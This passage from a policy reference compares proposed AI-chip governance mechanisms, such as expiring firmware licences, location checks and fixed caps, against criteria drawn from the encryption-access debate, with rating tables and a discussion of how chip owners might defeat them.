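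- **Transparency.** Can outsiders examine the design and learn how the authorities use it?
- **Cost.** What does it cost, including lost sales, and who pays?
- **International effects.** How would foreign buyers and governments react?
- **Oversight.** Who has to approve each use, and who can detect misuse?

This section leaves out Levy and Robinson's second principle, because it is advice to investigators, and the Carnegie group's concern about unequal policing, because it has no close equivalent in data centres. The National Academies' question about existing law falls partly under oversight.

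The tables apply these tests to one version of each design: Petrie's firmware licences, a guarantee processor that only reports, a software ping, a cap set with fuses, cloud companies' records of chip use, and published firmware for a root of trust. The ratings are judgements about how each design would change today's situation, the comparison the Carnegie group recommends.

| Design | Effectiveness | Security of others | Privacy | Limits on scale |
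|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Partly: would stop ordinary smugglers, but perhaps not a state | Passes: a stolen licence key opens no data and stops no chip | Passes: shows who has which chips, not what they compute | Fails: one key covers every chip |
| Workload attestation | Partly: a skilled owner may forge reports | Partly: a flaw could expose a model | Partly: a short certificate reveals little, a full log much more | Partly: a chip's key forges one chip's reports, but the maker's key could certify many fakes |
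| Location checks | Partly: produce leads, but smuggled chips can stay silent | Passes: little new code, and no power to stop a chip | Partly: the records add up to a map of computing capacity | Fails: one database could cover every exported chip |
| Fixed caps | Partly: buyers can use more chips or better software | Passes: no key or command to steal | Passes: send no reports | Passes: nobody can change them remotely |
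| Outside detection | Partly: finds large rented runs but misses private clusters | Passes: adds nothing to the chip | Partly: usage records can reveal business plans | Partly: each company sees only its own customers |
| Open firmware | Partly: exposes bad code but not altered circuits | Passes: outsiders can report flaws, though attackers can look for them too | Passes: reveals nothing about the owner | Partly: the maker's key still covers every chip, as it does now |

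| Design | Transparency | Cost | International effects | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Passes: owners know the rules and their remaining allowance | Partly: cheap firmware, but a permanent licensing service | Fails: foreign owners need another government's continuing approval | Partly: logs can show approvals more easily than refusals |
| Workload attestation | Partly: the checking software can be public, but the AI chip's design is not | Fails: needs new hardware and years of development | Partly: rivals could use it if they inspected it together | Partly: reports show which software made them, but the questions can change |
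| Location checks | Passes: a public method that owners know about | Passes: estimates range from under $1 million over several years to about $12.5 million a year | Partly: could allow more exports, but foreign governments may dislike the records | Partly: people review each alarm, but one department may hold all the data |
| Fixed caps | Passes: buyers can measure the limit | Partly: cheap to enforce, but every owner loses speed | Partly: China bought capped chips and still suspected backdoors | Passes: a laboratory can check samples before export |
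| Outside detection | Partly: thresholds can be public, but customers may not know they were flagged | Passes: uses records that companies already keep | Partly: customers can move to providers abroad | Partly: auditors can check reports, but officials may reuse the data |
| Open firmware | Passes: anyone can read the code | Partly: publishing is cheap, but checking finished chips is not | Passes: a rival state can review and compile it | Partly: changes are visible, but owners may be unable to refuse them |

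### How the ratings for expiring licences were reached

The National Academies committee first asks whether an approach works at all, and says that one nobody can demonstrate is "unlikely to warrant further consideration". Licences for AI chips have no public prototype, but similar parts already work in commercial products, so it would be harsh to fail the licences only for lacking a prototype.

How much success is enough depends on the policy's purpose. Levy and Robinson accept that investigators will sometimes fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, sets a similarly modest goal for chip firmware, which is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. If licences had disabled 70% of the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, 42,000 would still have worked. That would be a useful result for export controls but a poor one for a treaty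 meant to prevent even one dangerous training run.

The committee also asks how long an approach will last. Petrie lists several ways an owner might defeat the firmware, including using the chip in a way that avoids the meter check or disabling the part that halts the chip. Petrie has no general defence against the second because it depends on how the maker builds the chip. The plan is to replace the firmware with stronger hardware after two to four years and keep the same licence format. The rating for effectiveness is therefore "partly".

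On security, the committee asks what happens if someone steals the credentials, whether anyone would notice, and whether the authorities could cancel them. The theft of a licence key would be hard to detect, and the key would be hard to cancel. That is bad for the regulator, but the thief could not harm other owners, so licences pass this test.

They also pass the privacy test, because an application only has to identify the owner and the chips. The rating would fall to "partly" if the regulator demanded workload reports before each renewal.

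Licences fail on scale because the Carnegie group's specificity principle rules out a master key. Each licence works on only one chip, but the same key signs all of them. If the maker used separate keys for different batches, as Petrie has suggested, the rating would rise to "partly".

The transparency test is easier to meet because the design's security depends on secret keys, so the design itself can be public. Petrie wants auditors and independent researchers to attack it before release. Chipmakers might otherwise put low cost and customer convenience ahead of security.

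The firmware would be cheap to develop. The larger costs are the licensing service and the business lost when customers go elsewhere, which the National Academies committee counts as a cost. Nobody knows how many foreign buyers would leave, so even the answer "partly" is uncertain.

From a foreign buyer's point of view, chip licensing clearly fails the international test, since American officials could refuse to renew a license at any time. The Carnegie group also warns that other countries, including countries with weaker courts, copy American policies. If the United States licensed the chips it exported, China could do the same with its own.

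The Carnegie group's oversight test requires legal approval before police open a phone. A licensing regulator could refuse a renewal without such approval, but a law could require approval, so licences get "partly" instead of "fails".

That makes three passes, three partial passes and two failures. Combining them into a single score would be misleading, because an official trying to stop smuggling might care most about effectiveness, while a foreign hospital would care more about who can refuse its renewal.

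### The owner as the attacker

All four frameworks assume that encryption protects people, such as a phone's owner or someone sending messages, against outsiders. A mechanism in an AI chip restrains the chip's owner, who has the hardware and can spend months attacking it. Copy protection has the same problem, because a film company has to sell customers a disc and a player that can decode it while stopping them from copying the film.

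The record of copy protection is mixed. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software DVD player and published a program that could decrypt DVDs. In 2010 hackers discovered that Sony had reused a number that should have been random, which let them calculate the signing key for PlayStation 3 software. But Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted piracy for most of its commercial life.

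Software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC relied on Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, to keep the PC's owner from copying the film. Attestation would use the same kind of technology to keep an AI chip's owner from faking a report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls SGX's history "cautionary" because researchers kept finding new attacks. One attack, Foreshadow, read data that SGX was supposed to hide, and another, SGAxe, extracted attestation keys. Intel later removed SGX from its consumer processors.

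Computing power is harder to pirate than a film, though. One person who decrypts a film can send copies to millions of people, but physically breaking the licence check on one AI chip unlocks only that chip. If each chip took a specialist one day, a team of 20 would need about four months to unlock the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case. A firmware flaw would remove this advantage, since a program could exploit it on all 2,400 chips within hours.

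The frameworks consider evasion. The National Academies committee asks how easily users could disable an access system, and one of the Carnegie group's nine test scenarios involves a suspect who tries to lock the police out. But Abelson and colleagues point out that a criminal can usually switch to another messaging app, whereas a smuggler has few alternatives to the best American chips. Preventing owners from evading controls therefore matters more for chips than for phones. A single rating for "security" also combines two different risks, that owners will evade the controls and that outsiders will shut the chips down.

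Copy protection is also backed by law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts tools for bypassing it, and security researchers complained that the law made them afraid to publish flaws. The government has since added exemptions for good-faith research. A law against tampering with chip mechanisms could discourage the same researchers, so its drafters would need to answer Abelson and colleagues' question about an exemption for research.

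### Tests the frameworks lack

The frameworks also pay little attention to loss of service. In each of its scenarios, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace group asks whether someone could compromise one phone or many, but not whether phones would stop working if the access system failed. This omission made sense for key escrow, because its failure would not have stopped any phone. Abelson and colleagues come closer to addressing loss of service when they ask about reliability and whether the rules would cover machines that control power grids.

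Three additional tests would help to fill these gaps. They are this reference's own and do not come from the four frameworks:

- **Owner attack.** What does it cost an owner to defeat the mechanism on one chip, and does that make the next chip much cheaper?
- **Continuity.** If the mechanism or its operator fails, how many honest owners lose service, and can they restart without permission?
- **Later tightening.** Can anyone make the restrictions stricter after the sale, and can the owner refuse or appeal first?

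| Design | Owner attack | Continuity | Later tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Partly: physical attacks are slow, but a firmware flaw could free every chip | Fails: chips stop if renewals stop | Fails: the issuer can add conditions to the next renewal |
| Workload attestation | Partly: each stolen chip key forges reports for only one chip | Partly: reporting stops nothing, but a processor on the data path can break | Partly: owners may refuse an update, at the cost of suspicion |
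| Location checks | Partly: an owner can ignore a ping but can't easily fake a fast reply | Passes: a failed check leads to questions | Partly: a later update could add restrictions |
| Fixed caps | Passes: owners can't easily restore disabled circuits | Passes: nothing to renew | Passes: nobody can lower the cap |
| Outside detection | Partly: owners can split or disguise a run | Passes: a faulty alarm doesn't stop the chip | Partly: a regulator can lower the reporting threshold |
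| Open firmware | Partly: the owner can study the code too | Partly: reviewers may find faults before release | Partly: owners can see a new restriction but may have to accept it |

These tests distinguish licences from location checks more clearly than the encryption tests do. Both designs fail on scale in the earlier table, but a fault in the licensing system could stop a data centre, while a faulty location ping would usually cause only an investigation.

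A regulator could also set a numerical limit on disruption, such as a rule that no single failure may stop more than 1% of licensed chips within a month. With 30-day licences, evenly spread renewal dates and no reserves, a broken licensing server would stop more than 1% of chips after about seven hours. The regulator could meet the limit by letting every chip hold a second full licence in reserve.

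### Do tests about content apply to chips?

Some supporters of location checks would object to using these frameworks at all. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls comparisons with Clipper "misguided", partly because a ping can't read anyone's data. The frameworks' wording partly supports this argument. The first National Academies question is about access to readable data, the Carnegie group limited its analysis to phones, and Levy and Robinson say their principles do not cover every kind of government access.

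But a scheme can avoid one well-known fault and still have others. Levy and Robinson rejected global key escrow and suggested that a messaging company could secretly add a police officer to a suspect's chat, writing that "you don't even have to touch the encryption" to do this. *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (Franklin and Thompson, 2019) describes a reply from 47 signatories, including 23 civil society organisations. The *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) argued that the plan would undermine the systems that tell users who is in a conversation, and could introduce accidental flaws and new kinds of abuse. It also accused Levy and Robinson of breaking their own principles on trust and transparency. EFF, an American digital rights group, said the plan was still a compulsory backdoor.

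This precedent shows that leaving the encryption intact does not answer every objection. But the secret participant would still have read people's messages, so the precedent doesn't show how strong the remaining objections are when a mechanism reveals no content.

An example in "Keys Under Doormats" is closer to the case of AI chips. Abelson and colleagues compare compulsory access to a rule that every aeroplane must be controllable from the ground. Such control might help in a hijacking, but they say it would be enormously complex, expensive and risky. The example involves nobody's private data, so they evidently thought some of their objections also applied to control over a machine. It fits a remote off command well, an expiring licence fairly well, and a ping poorly, because a ping controls nothing.

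The objection therefore justifies dropping particular questions for particular designs, but not discarding the frameworks. Questions about forward secrecy are almost irrelevant to all six designs, and the privacy test barely applies to a fixed cap. Cost, foreign reactions and oversight matter even when a mechanism reads no data, and a licence that can stop a chip needs at least as much oversight as a warrant to open a phone.
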